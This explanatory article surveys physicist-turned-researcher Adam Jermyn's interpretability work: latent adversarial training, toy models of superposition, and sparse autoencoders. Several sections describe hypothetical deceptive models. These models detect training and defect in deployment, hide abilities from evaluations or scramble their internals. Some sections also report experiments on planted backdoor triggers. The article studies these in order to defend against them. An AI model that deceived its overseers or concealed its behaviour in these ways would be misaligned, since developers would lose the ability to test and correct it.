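# Adam Jermyn on interpretability as a route to AI alignment

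## Why did Adam Jermyn want to look inside AI models?

Adam Jermyn is a physicist who studied stars before moving to AI safety in 2022. He later joined the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His field is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine a neural network's internal activity and weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to work out what computation it performs. Nobody writes that computation by hand, so even the people who train a network cannot simply read off why it gives a particular answer. Jermyn became interested in the subject because of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend.

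Jermyn's website, as of February 2026, lists a physics degree from Caltech (2015), a doctorate in astronomy from Cambridge (2018), a year at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics and a fellowship from 2019 to 2022 at the Flatiron Institute's Center for Computational Astrophysics. According to the Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D*, his work at Flatiron covered software for modelling how stars evolve, and convection and turbulence inside them. He then became an independent researcher in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Hertz Foundation's undated profile, *Adam Jermyn, PhD*, lists him as a Member of Technical Staff at Anthropic. He explains the switch only briefly on his website, saying he thinks advanced AI "will be a transformative technology soon" and wants the transformation to go well. He names two interests there, interpretability and inner alignment. Inner alignment is the question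 of whether a model that scores well in training has learned the goal its trainers intended.

In 2022 Jermyn mostly published alone, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where AI safety researchers post and debate ideas. Posts and comments under his name alone show his own opinion. In one comment, he was "stunned (and heartened!)" at how many skilled people were moving into interpretability from other fields. A joint paper shows what its authors agreed to, and a credit as editor of a team's research update shows neither his own opinion nor an agreed one. Even a sole byline needs some care, because *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) appears under only his name in the list of his posts but links to a page on Anthropic's site. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, from the same month, has nineteen names on it.

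### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network consists of small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes on a single number, its activation. The network's latent state is the set of all its activations while it processes an input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French".

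Neural networks are hard to read partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated features. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with others.

A network with two neurons can represent three features, such as French text, dogs and computer code. Two activations fix a point on a plane, and a plane has room for three arrows at 120 degrees to one another. French might move the pair of activations to (1, 0), dogs to (−0.5, 0.87) and code to (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer can recover a feature by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's arrow. For a French text with no dogs or code in it, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the layer only has to ignore negative numbers. A French text about dogs gives 0.5,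 0.5 and −1, which is weaker but still correct. If all three features occur together, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. This scheme, called superposition, works as long as features seldom coincide. But it makes the network harder to read, because the first neuron responds to all three features and the second to both dogs and code. Superposition became the subject of Jermyn's toy-model papers later in 2022.

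Jermyn wanted to look inside networks to find deception. A deceptive model behaves well in training because it detects that it is being trained, and would behave differently in deployment. Ordinary testing feeds a model inputs and grades the outputs. If the model can tell a test from real use, good grades are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use, and training has no bad behaviour to correct. Extra tests help only if the model mistakes one for deployment or one happens to contain the cue that triggers the bad behaviour, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all.

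### Latent adversarial training

The standard response to hidden failures is adversarial training, which finds inputs on which the model does badly and trains it on them. For a deceptive model, those inputs must be realistic enough to pass for the real world. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, a post of 29 June, proposed letting the adversary change the model's latent state directly instead of finding an input. This is a form of relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary may offer any evidence that the model could misbehave, even without an input that makes it do so.

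Jermyn calls the model in training the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. In each round of training, the Agent processes an input x, which gives a latent state s(x) and an output y(s). The Surgeon receives x, s and y, and searches for a change δs such that the new output, y(s + δs), does badly on the loss L, which measures error. The trainer then adjusts the Agent's weights to lower L(y(s + δs)), treating δs as a constant. The change could be as simple as adding 5 to one neuron's activation. The Surgeon can find it by working out which activations raise the loss fastest and changing those, or by random search.

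He pictured the Surgeon as similar to a fuzzer, a program that feeds odd data to software to see what breaks. A Surgeon as complicated as the Agent might have a goal of its own and train the Agent to serve it. He admitted it was "just an intuition" that a simple Surgeon could find useful changes in a large and complicated Agent, and much of the method's appeal depends on that intuition.

His main example is a model that defects only if it sees a valid solution to a hard cryptographic problem. No tester can trigger the defection through the model's input without first solving the problem. But somewhere in the middle of the network, a switch flips when the solution appears, and the Surgeon only needs to find that switch. Once the Surgeon flips it, the model defects during training, the loss jumps, and training can correct the behaviour. Jermyn compares the Surgeon to intrusive thoughts, because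 it forces the idea of harming people on the Agent in the middle of a harmless task, and the Agent learns not to act on it.

An unrestricted Surgeon would always win. If the aim is a language model that never writes the word "kill", the Surgeon can push the last layer's activations towards that word, which would teach researchers nothing about safety. Jermyn therefore proposed barring it from the last few layers, limiting it to perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and bounding the size of each change (+5 is acceptable, a billion is not). He expected researchers to find the right limits on small models, where it is easy to notice a Surgeon that wins every time, and to loosen them as the Agent became more robust. Interpretability has a supporting role in this plan, because people would have to use it to inspect the final layers, which the Surgeon cannot change. Jermyn thought this plausible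 as long as the number of these layers did not grow with the size of the model.

One commenter pointed out that the size limit causes a problem in the cryptographic example. Suppose the switch is a single activation that becomes very large when the model sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody is known to have factored. A Surgeon limited to small changes cannot flip it directly. It would have to nudge the many activations that feed the switch, and finding the right nudges might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the changes instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large edit or many small ones. In his reply under *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn accepted the point and looked for a ceiling based on the Agent's weights. With N neurons in each of d layers and weights of about 1, activations should not grow much beyond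 N^d. For a deep network that ceiling is so high that it rules out almost nothing, so a useful limit would have to come from a tighter bound, which he also gave.

### Does the training remove the switch or hide it?

The method also assumes that the Surgeon can understand what it finds. Jermyn had a "weak suspicion" that early deception looks like a small circuit that detects training, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour. A Surgeon that reached the switch early enough could expose it. A model that had been deceptive for longer might have steered its own training until its internals were effectively encrypted. Jermyn offered no remedy for that case, writing "Once the model is deceptive its really game-over", so the method has to run from the start of training.

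A commenter called Jozdien saw a problem even for models that aren't trying to hide anything. Training rewards the Agent for withstanding the Surgeon, which it can do by no longer acting on bad thoughts, or by scrambling its internals so that the Surgeon can't find the switch. Jermyn agreed that this pressure exists. He wondered how easily training could produce "encrypted" internals compared with the "actually robust" ones he hoped for. Jozdien answered that "encrypted" need only mean slightly beyond the Surgeon's reach, and Jermyn conceded that this could happen. His question then became whether anyone could build a Surgeon strong enough to find everything that matters, yet weak enough for a well-behaved model to beat.

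Stephen Casper, who later led experiments on the method, replied in the same thread that a model could scramble itself only if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them, which is hard. His reply addresses a model that hides on purpose, but Jozdien's worry requires only that training settle on the easiest way to lower the loss.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, thank Jermyn for his post, along with Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, who had written on related ideas in 2019. Earlier researchers had perturbed latent states to protect image classifiers against small changes to pixels. Casper's team asked whether the method also helps with failures that nobody has foreseen. They poisoned the training data to plant backdoors, meaning bad responses to particular triggers. They then trained the models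 further on clean data, without the triggers, using ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training or, for comparison, random noise in the latent state. They capped the overall size of the change the latent adversary could make, much like the budget the commenter had proposed.

The results varied widely by task. The team measured each method's trade-off between accuracy on normal data and resistance to attack. For an image classifier, the latent method improved that trade-off by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training against 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack. The margin was also 68% for removing backdoors triggered by a small image patch, but only 1.5% for those triggered by a natural feature. For a classifier that flags descriptions of injuries, the margins were about 1%. With Llama 2, a chat model of 7 billion parameters, the team planted the same eight backdoors in two experiments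 with different training data. The latent method did better in one and worse in the other, which was the only time it did worse in the study. At some settings, each of the three methods, including random noise, entrenched a backdoor further. Casper and colleagues also found the latent method sensitive to the choice of layer, and could give no principled way to set the size of the perturbation.

A targeted version did better. In the experiments by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the adversary looks for a latent change that makes the model produce a specific harmful answer, and the model learns to prefer the harmless answer in spite of it. The team took five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, and assumed that a defender knows roughly what the bad behaviour looks like but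 does not know the trigger. They compared ordinary preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, with the same training plus a latent adversary. A separate model scored how safe the answers were when the trigger was present:

| Trigger phrase | Before | Preference training | With latent adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
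| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

The cost in general knowledge, by a standard exam-style benchmark, was less than one percentage point compared with preference training alone.

The same paper has evidence on hiding. The team trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them for up to 20 steps on a single batch of two examples. On average, the retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when the team had not used a latent adversary, and 59.9% when they had. Two examples cannot teach a model much biology, so much of the knowledge must have survived with or without the adversary. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the idea that the method removes the circuits behind bad behaviour. Jozdien's objection therefore still stands, though the latent adversary seems to help.

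*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the papers by Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues in 2025. Together they support the core of the cryptographic example by showing that a search through latent states can disarm a switch whose trigger nobody knows. They don't settle Jermyn's harder case. The team behind the targeted version suggests that it solves the problem of sleeper agents, models with backdoors that survive safety training. But people had planted these backdoors, the models had no goal that hiding would serve, and all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Neither team started at the beginning of training, which Jermyn thought necessary for dealing with real deception.

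### When tests find nothing

Latent adversarial training tries to prevent deception. A few months later, Jermyn asked what a developer should conclude when it looks for deception and sees little. In *Smoke without fire is scary*, posted on 4 October, Jermyn (2022) imagines an AI lab that measures the abilities deception requires, such as awareness of being in training or planning beyond the current training run. The score rises with model size but falls for the largest models. Those models may be safer, or they may be good enough at deception to hide these abilities. Jermyn leans towards the second explanation because abilities rarely shrink as models grow, though he allows that some alignment problems might get easier with scale.

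He suggested four checks. The first is to use transparency tools to "figure out what the model is doing". The second is to impair the large model, for example by randomly disturbing its activations. Damage should not improve a real ability, so if the score goes up, the model was holding back. The third is to test the model on very different data, in case it mistakes the change for deployment. The fourth is to look at which abilities declined, since a drop in planning would be much harder to explain innocently than a drop in a narrower trait. He expected to learn the most from middle-sized models, which might be just capable enough to attempt deception but still bad enough at it to get caught.

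Several readers objected that if signs of deception are evidence of deception, their absence cannot be evidence of it too. A commenter under *Smoke without fire is scary* settled most of this with a small calculation. Suppose a model is equally likely to be honest, clumsily deceptive or skilfully deceptive, and a test catches only the clumsy kind. After a clean result, the probability of any deception falls from 2/3 to 1/2, as the objectors said it must. But the probability of skilful deception rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so Jermyn's argument holds for skilful deception, which is the kind it is about.

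He saw a deeper difficulty with behavioural tests, which is that a deceptive model may anticipate them. If it works out that a falling score arouses suspicion, it can make the score level off instead. He concluded that labs should fix a "trusted level" of deceptive ability in advance and not deploy models above it, because no behavioural result is reliable past that point. Setting the level would be hard, and so would getting rival labs to respect it.

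Interpretability is the only check he exempts from this problem, and the exemption shows most clearly why he wanted to look inside models. A deceptive model can choose its behaviour to fit the occasion, but its internals must contain whatever produces that choice. In his June post, however, he thought a deceptive model might make its internals unreadable, so the exemption goes further than that post supports. He also had no procedure for the first check. Alex Flint, another commenter, agreed that researchers need methods that go beyond behaviour and added that they did not yet know how to use them well.

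### What the predictive-models paper asks of interpretability

Early in 2023, Jermyn and four co-authors proposed a plan that uses interpretability mainly as a check. Their paper, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023), treats a language model as a predictor of the world. The model learns to predict text that people have gathered from the internet, and they compare the gathering process to a camera pointed at the world. A user could give such a model a prompt that leads it to predict what careful human researchers would write after long work on alignment, and then use the answer.

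They argue that a predictor is less likely than other models to become deceptive. A deceptive model can have a very simple goal of its own, because it can work out during training what its trainers want and do that. This gives it an advantage over an honest model when the intended goal is complicated, as "satisfy human preferences" is. Predicting the next word is a simple goal for a model that already understands the world, so a model that honestly pursues it needs little extra machinery. They still want some way to verify the outcome. Like Jermyn in his solo post, they are wary of trying to contain a deceptive model, so they would use interpretability to spot earlier warning signs, such as long-term goals or a model's understanding of its own situation.

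Hubinger and colleagues' other request concerns a model's "camera", meaning how it gets from its picture of the world to its output. A model might assume its data comes from a fixed physical process, such as the collection of certain websites between 2015 and 2022. Or it might consider every process that could have produced the data, including a simulation run by another AI, and begin to predict what that AI would show it. The two kinds of model can give the same answers throughout training. Hubinger and colleagues expect that only interpretability, not theory, can establish how the camera works in real models.

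Further training on human feedback makes the uncertainty worse. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger and colleagues write that a model that earns high marks for helpfulness could be predicting either a helpful AI or an AI that pretends to be helpful, since both would earn those marks. They say it is critical to understand what world the model is predicting, and ask for more research on how rewards shape that prediction.

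Hubinger and colleagues' most ambitious hope is for tools that could edit a model's understanding of the world, so that a user could, for instance, tell the model directly that no other AIs exist. Such tools would remove several of the plan's main dangers, though the researchers do not think the plan strictly needs them.

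## Why did he treat superposition as an obstacle, and could models be built without it?

In October 2022 Jermyn still had no procedure for inspecting a model's internals, and two papers he helped write that autumn deal with one reason this was hard. A large network is too big to understand all at once, so researchers need to split it into parts they can understand one at a time. Polysemantic neurons make it hard to use individual neurons, the obvious choice, as those parts. Each one responds to several features, so when it fires, a researcher can't tell which feature is present. Reading a whole network neuron by neuron therefore gives mostly ambiguous results.

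The point about needing separate parts comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, an Anthropic paper that Jermyn did not co-write. They also explain why neurons are the natural place to look for such parts. A network applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which sets the directions corresponding to single neurons apart from all others and may encourage features to line up with them. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, many neurons responded to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. Such neurons seemed rare in large language models, and Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as the explanation.

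In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger write that polysemantic neurons are "much harder to characterize" because they can serve several distinct functions. They don't mention deception in their introduction, so the link to safety comes from Jermyn's solo posts.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition, until then mostly a guess about why neurons look messy, in a network small enough to check. The network had to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, it gave the two most important ones their own directions and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning seldom present, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. It stored the extra features only if it ended in a ReLU, an activation function that replaces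 negative numbers with zero and so can filter out faint interference. A purely linear network always kept just the most important features.

### How much room does a feature get?

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked how a network should divide its limited room. Most of the group worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Jermyn was a co-author from the Flatiron Institute. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself. If W_i is the arrow that represents feature i, its capacity is

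C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

The top of the fraction measures the arrow's own length, and the bottom adds to this its overlap with every other arrow. Suppose two features share a single dimension, with arrows +1 and −1. For either feature the top is 1 and the bottom is 1 + 1, so each has a capacity of 1/2. The three arrows at 120 degrees that represented French, dogs and code in two dimensions have a capacity of 2/3 each. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature that the network ignores has a capacity of 0. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions.

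Training therefore has a fixed amount of capacity to divide among features to reduce the loss. At the best allocation, a little extra capacity must reduce the loss equally for every feature that has a partial share, or moving some from one feature to another would lower the loss. Whether features share capacity at all depends on how the benefit changes as a feature gets more of it. With diminishing returns, the first half-unit reduces the loss more than the second, so it is better to give two equally important features half a unit each. With increasing returns, it is better to give one of them the whole unit.

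Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network whose neurons square their input. In the smallest case, the network has one neuron and must output x₁² + x₂². If it feeds the neuron x₁ − x₂, the result is x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂. Sparsity favours sharing because this result is wrong only when both features are present. Their loss formula uses the kurtosis k, which is high when a variable is usually near zero and occasionally large. The loss is 4(k − 1)/(k + 1) if the features share the neuron, at the best scale, and k − 1 if the network drops one of them. A feature that is present one time in 64, with a random sign and a fixed size, has k = 64, so the loss is about 3.9 with sharing and 63 with a feature dropped. The two options tie at k = 3, the kurtosis of a bell curve, and at or below that value there is no reason to share.

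When many features differ in importance, the most important get a full dimension each, the least important get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. Sparsity widens the middle group. At k = 5, a feature gets a share if it has at least half the importance needed for a full dimension, while at k = 64 about a thirtieth is enough. If language is made up of a huge number of rare features, as both groups assumed, then on this account polysemantic neurons are the normal result of good training.

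When the group announced the paper on LessWrong, they wrote that they were "not sure" how important or useful it was, and that it felt more like a side project for Redwood. They suspected that the capacity framework captures something real about training, but that what happens in large models is much messier. A reader asked whether changing the returns could stop features from sharing. One of the researchers replied that sharing seems to be optimal when features are sparse and similar in importance, so a network without it might perform worse.

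### Equal loss, different neurons

A month later, Jermyn and colleagues found toy networks in which clean neurons did not reduce performance. They invented the features, so they knew what a clean neuron should respond to. There are 512 features, and each has a 1 in 64 chance of being present in a given sample, so about eight are present at once. Each feature that is present has a random strength between 0 and 1. A fixed random projection compresses the 512 strengths into 64 numbers, which form the network's input. Each neuron in the first layer adds a constant called the bias to its weighted sum of the inputs and applies a ReLU. The second layer combines the neurons' activations into 512 outputs, and training pushes these to match the original strengths. The neurons have their own layer, so the researchers could change how many there are without changing anything else.

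To score a neuron, they turned on one feature at a time at full strength and recorded the neuron's activation. The neuron's score is its largest activation divided by the sum of its activations. A neuron that activates at 1 for one feature, 0.25 for another and 0 for the rest scores 0.8. They counted a neuron as monosemantic only if it scored above 0.999, and said the exact threshold was arbitrary.

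They then trained several networks with 1,024 neurons each, varying only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. All of them reached the same loss, so a developer who looked only at performance could not have told them apart. But the network trained at the highest rate was far easier to interpret than the others. In that network, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

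The clean neurons had moderately negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias suits this task because random directions in 64 dimensions are never quite at right angles, so a neuron tuned to one feature also picks up a little of many others. The negative bias keeps the neuron's output at zero until its input is too strong to be interference alone.

That gave Jermyn and colleagues a way to steer training. They lowered every starting bias by 1, so that no neuron fired. A network in this state can't learn, because small changes to its weights don't affect its output. They therefore added weight decay on the biases, which gradually shrank them towards zero until neurons began to fire and the network could learn normally. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried,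 with about the same loss as before. The exact starting bias hardly mattered as long as it was below roughly −1/8. Penalising activations directly, which is the more usual method, produced similarly monosemantic neurons, but too strong a penalty hurts performance.

The method also worked when some features were much more common than others, and on a task that converts one random projection into another. It was less reliable and needed a slower decay when the network had to compute absolute values. On that task, the cleaner networks had a lower loss than the messier ones.

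Each steered network still had 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than its 64 inputs. Networks with 32 inputs had 33, and those with 128 had 130. A clean neuron does not respond to faint features because its bias cancels them. Jermyn and colleagues found that the polysemantic neurons together pass the input through almost linearly, so the output still carries some evidence of features too weak to trigger their own neurons. They could not explain why the count was always slightly higher than the number of inputs.

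They had less success with the networks they had not steered, and wrote that the most polysemantic ones use an algorithm "we do not understand", although they had built these networks, knew every feature and had only two layers to explain. This failure is better evidence that polysemantic neurons are an obstacle than anything in the general argument, though it comes from one kind of toy network.

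### The price of extra neurons

Clean networks needed a lot of neurons. Steering lowered the loss slightly in networks with more neurons than features, but raised it slightly in those with 256, 384 or 512 neurons. Jermyn and colleagues conclude that even a network with fewer neurons than features can become cleaner without raising the loss, but in their comparison this holds only for such networks with 128 neurons or fewer. Clean neurons also depended on sparse features. They became scarcer as the average number of features present approached 64, the number of inputs, and almost none were left at about twice that level.

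Extra neurons also take more computation. The researchers tried to reduce it by randomly removing connections between neurons before training. Even modest removal raised the loss so much that an ordinary, fully connected network did better with the same computation. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Jermyn mentioned preliminary results from another approach, which removes the smallest weights during training and adds new connections elsewhere. It did much better than fixed random removal.

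The most serious objection, from a commenter there, was that the best toy networks had twice as many neurons as features, whereas the features of natural language surely outnumber the neurons in any real language model. Jermyn agreed that this was probably true, but thought a network might still have more neurons than *important* features, especially if it could have many more neurons and use only a few at a time. He added that when the toy networks had too few neurons, they represented some features cleanly and mixed others, but he didn't yet know whether this would hold in more realistic settings.

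His reply is less reassuring for safety than for interpretability in general. In the capacity account, a feature is important if it affects the loss. A feature that recognises a rare trigger, such as the solution to Jermyn's cryptographic problem, hardly affects the training loss. So even if his plan succeeded, the neurons that each respond to a single feature could mostly represent common features, while the features an inspector most needs to see when looking for deception still shared neurons with others. The Anthropic team he joined later gave up the architectural approach and turned to dictionary learning.

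### Are neurons cleaner than he thought?

In late 2026 several researchers disputed the premise that neurons in real models are too mixed to interpret. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce some of that evidence. Neurons in many current models can output both positive and negative numbers, so he counts each neuron as two "poles". He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained.

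These figures aren't comparable with the toy-model scores. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles. "One main job" also allows responses to related topics, as with a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to stories of other voyages. Such a neuron would probably score below 0.999 on the 2022 measure, yet a person can easily understand it. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds.

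His work on InceptionV1 is a more direct challenge to the capacity account. When he and others first studied that classifier, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Then 99–100% of them did after architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, with the same network size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories rather than several unrelated things. For example, a smaller network has one neuron for cars in general where a larger one has several for particular kinds of car.

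The toy networks could not have behaved like this, because Scherlis and colleagues and Jermyn and colleagues both made their features independent of one another, which left no broader category for a neuron to represent. A network without enough capacity for every feature could only mix unrelated features or drop some. Real data, however, contains many related features. If Cammarata is right, the mathematics of capacity is still correct, but its assumptions leave out the way real networks save space.

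In November, his colleagues published more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a different Qwen model, which sends each piece of text to a few specialised blocks called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations at each step, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

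The sparsity result looks weaker across a wider range of models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each token (a word or piece of a word). Someone tracing a larger model's computation would therefore have more neurons to follow. The experiment did not test whether each neuron has one job, but inneratom-ai plans to test that separately.

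Anthropic published its own reassessment, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), on 23 November. Jermyn is not an author. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic by the 2022 measure, which considers only what activates a neuron, but it contributes the word "John" in both cases.

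The 1% figure is a share of cases, not an estimate of how many neurons ever do unrelated jobs, but it suggests that some of the apparent mixing comes from looking only at inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons to detect harmful text. Neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

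Not everyone at Anthropic describes neurons this way. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still treated them as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They also describe a problem that would remain even if each unit represented only one feature. The parts of a language model pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has features, so connections between features overlap even if researchers know every feature perfectly. Two unrelated features can therefore appear strongly connected, which makes it hard to read the model's computation from its weights.

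Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reaches a compatible view through theory. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons, where she thinks interference would cause too much noise. On this view, networks do compress features, as the 2022 papers held, but those papers were wrong about where the compression does the most damage.

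If Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap are right, the argument that researchers need parts they can understand individually still holds, and neurons may be those parts. Jermyn's finding that equally good networks can differ greatly in how legible they are also fits Cammarata's experience with InceptionV1, where changing the architecture made the neurons legible. But legible neurons would not be enough to rule out deception. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and if 2–4% of them remained unexplained, as in Cammarata's audit of Qwen, that would leave roughly 27,000 to 53,000. The small deception circuit that Jermyn imagined in June 2022 could easily fit among them.

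## Why did he and his colleagues turn to dictionary learning, and how far did it scale?

Jermyn's toy models of 2022 suggested that developers could train networks to have neurons that each respond to one feature, with no loss in performance. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), he and six colleagues instead planned to leave a trained network unchanged and separate its features using dictionary learning, which breaks the network's activations into a sparse sum of many learned directions. They hoped that each direction would be one feature.

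In October, the team explained in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) why it had given up on building clean networks. The paper calls that approach "fundamentally non-viable" and gives a small counterexample. A model has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Each piece of text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. Developers train language models on cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p when the model gives the correct token a probability of p. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A, but in the other three quarters of cases it has to split its probability among three tokens, so the average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two tokens always remain possible, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore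 favours the mixed neuron. It carries more information because it fires half the time, and a yes-or-no signal is most informative when both answers are equally likely.

Jermyn trained his 2022 networks on squared error, which hides the problem. Suppose the one-neuron model still outputs a probability for each token, but its loss is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer (1 for the correct token and 0 for the others). If the neuron marks only A, the loss is 0 after A and 2/3 otherwise, which averages 1/2. If it marks A and B, the loss is 1/2 every time. When the average losses are equal, a developer can steer training towards the clean neuron without increasing the loss, as Jermyn did. Bricken and colleagues add that later work on more realistic tasks suggested his equal losses were specific to the task he chose.

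Brian Chen, another member of the team, constructed the counterexample. He also trained models whose neurons usually fired one at a time, but those neurons still responded to several features. Jermyn, one of the paper's five core contributors, drafted most of it with Chris Olah and Joshua Batson, so he helped publish the case against his own earlier approach. Chen and Olah described a stranger example in the January 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. One neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy", and the model used how strongly the neuron fired to distinguish them.

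The counterexample works only if there are fewer neurons than features. With four neurons, each feature could have its own, and the loss could reach zero. A LessWrong commenter made a less precise version of this argument to Jermyn in 2022, objecting that language surely has more features than a model has neurons. The counterexample doesn't show how mixed the neurons in real models are, and the 2026 measurements suggest they are less mixed than the team believed.

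### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

The team's tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network with two layers. The first layer, the encoder, turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature activations f. The second, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature and has length 1. W_e holds the weights that detect the features, and b_d and b_e are biases. Training minimises the average of

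L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the error in the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total feature activation, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each x from few features. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With the three arrows for French, dogs and code, a French text about dogs puts the network's two activations at (0.5, 0.87), which is one unit of French plus one of dogs. Because the three arrows sum to zero, two units of French, two of dogs and one of code give the same point. The L1 penalty is 2λ for the first description and 5λ for the second, so the autoencoder chooses the first, which is correct. But if the dictionary has a spare entry, the autoencoder can reduce the penalty to λ by learning a single feature for "French text about dogs". Bricken and colleagues worried about this. Their dictionaries contained hundreds of features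 for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics, and they suspected that the penalty might be partly responsible. They also thought that the model itself probably treats some of these combinations as units.

They tested the method on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. From 8 billion samples of its activations, they trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and they studied the 4,096-feature dictionary most closely. One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this feature, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron matches this feature, and the closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

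Jermyn supplied the human ratings of interpretability. Without knowing whether he was looking at a feature or a neuron, he formed a hypothesis about what it represented. He then scored how confident he was in the hypothesis, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both what activated the unit and how the unit affected the model's output. He looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, because many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to respond to only one when they activate most strongly. He scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, so he could not form any hypothesis about the typical neuron. The gap is very large, but he was the only rater and had helped write the scoring rules.

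The team also had Claude explain features and then use its explanations to predict when the features would activate. Features again did better than neurons. But when the researchers trained a dictionary on the model with its weights scrambled, the resulting features had a higher median score on this automated test than the real ones. Many of them responded to a single token, a pattern that is easy to explain but reveals little about a model. Jermyn, however, rated the real features higher.

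### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In January 2024, Jermyn and three colleagues at Anthropic described features from a model with eight layers. Features in the last layer resembled the simple ones from the one-layer model, while the middle layers had more abstract ones, such as descriptions of conflict between people. The researchers looked mainly for features relevant to safety, and they compared their labels to a biologist's field notes. By then the team had also applied the method to models with billions of parameters. Many features in those larger models responded to the same concept, such as uniqueness, in several languages.

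Larger dictionaries had more dead features, which never activate and so waste computation. In very large ones, more than half the features could be dead. A dead feature can't learn while its output stays at zero, like the silenced neurons in Jermyn's toy networks of 2022. Jermyn and Adly Templeton proposed a remedy called ghost grads. It runs the dead features a second time with an exponential function in place of the ReLU, which keeps their output above zero, and trains them to predict whatever the live features failed to reconstruct. This roughly doubled the computation but often left no dead features.

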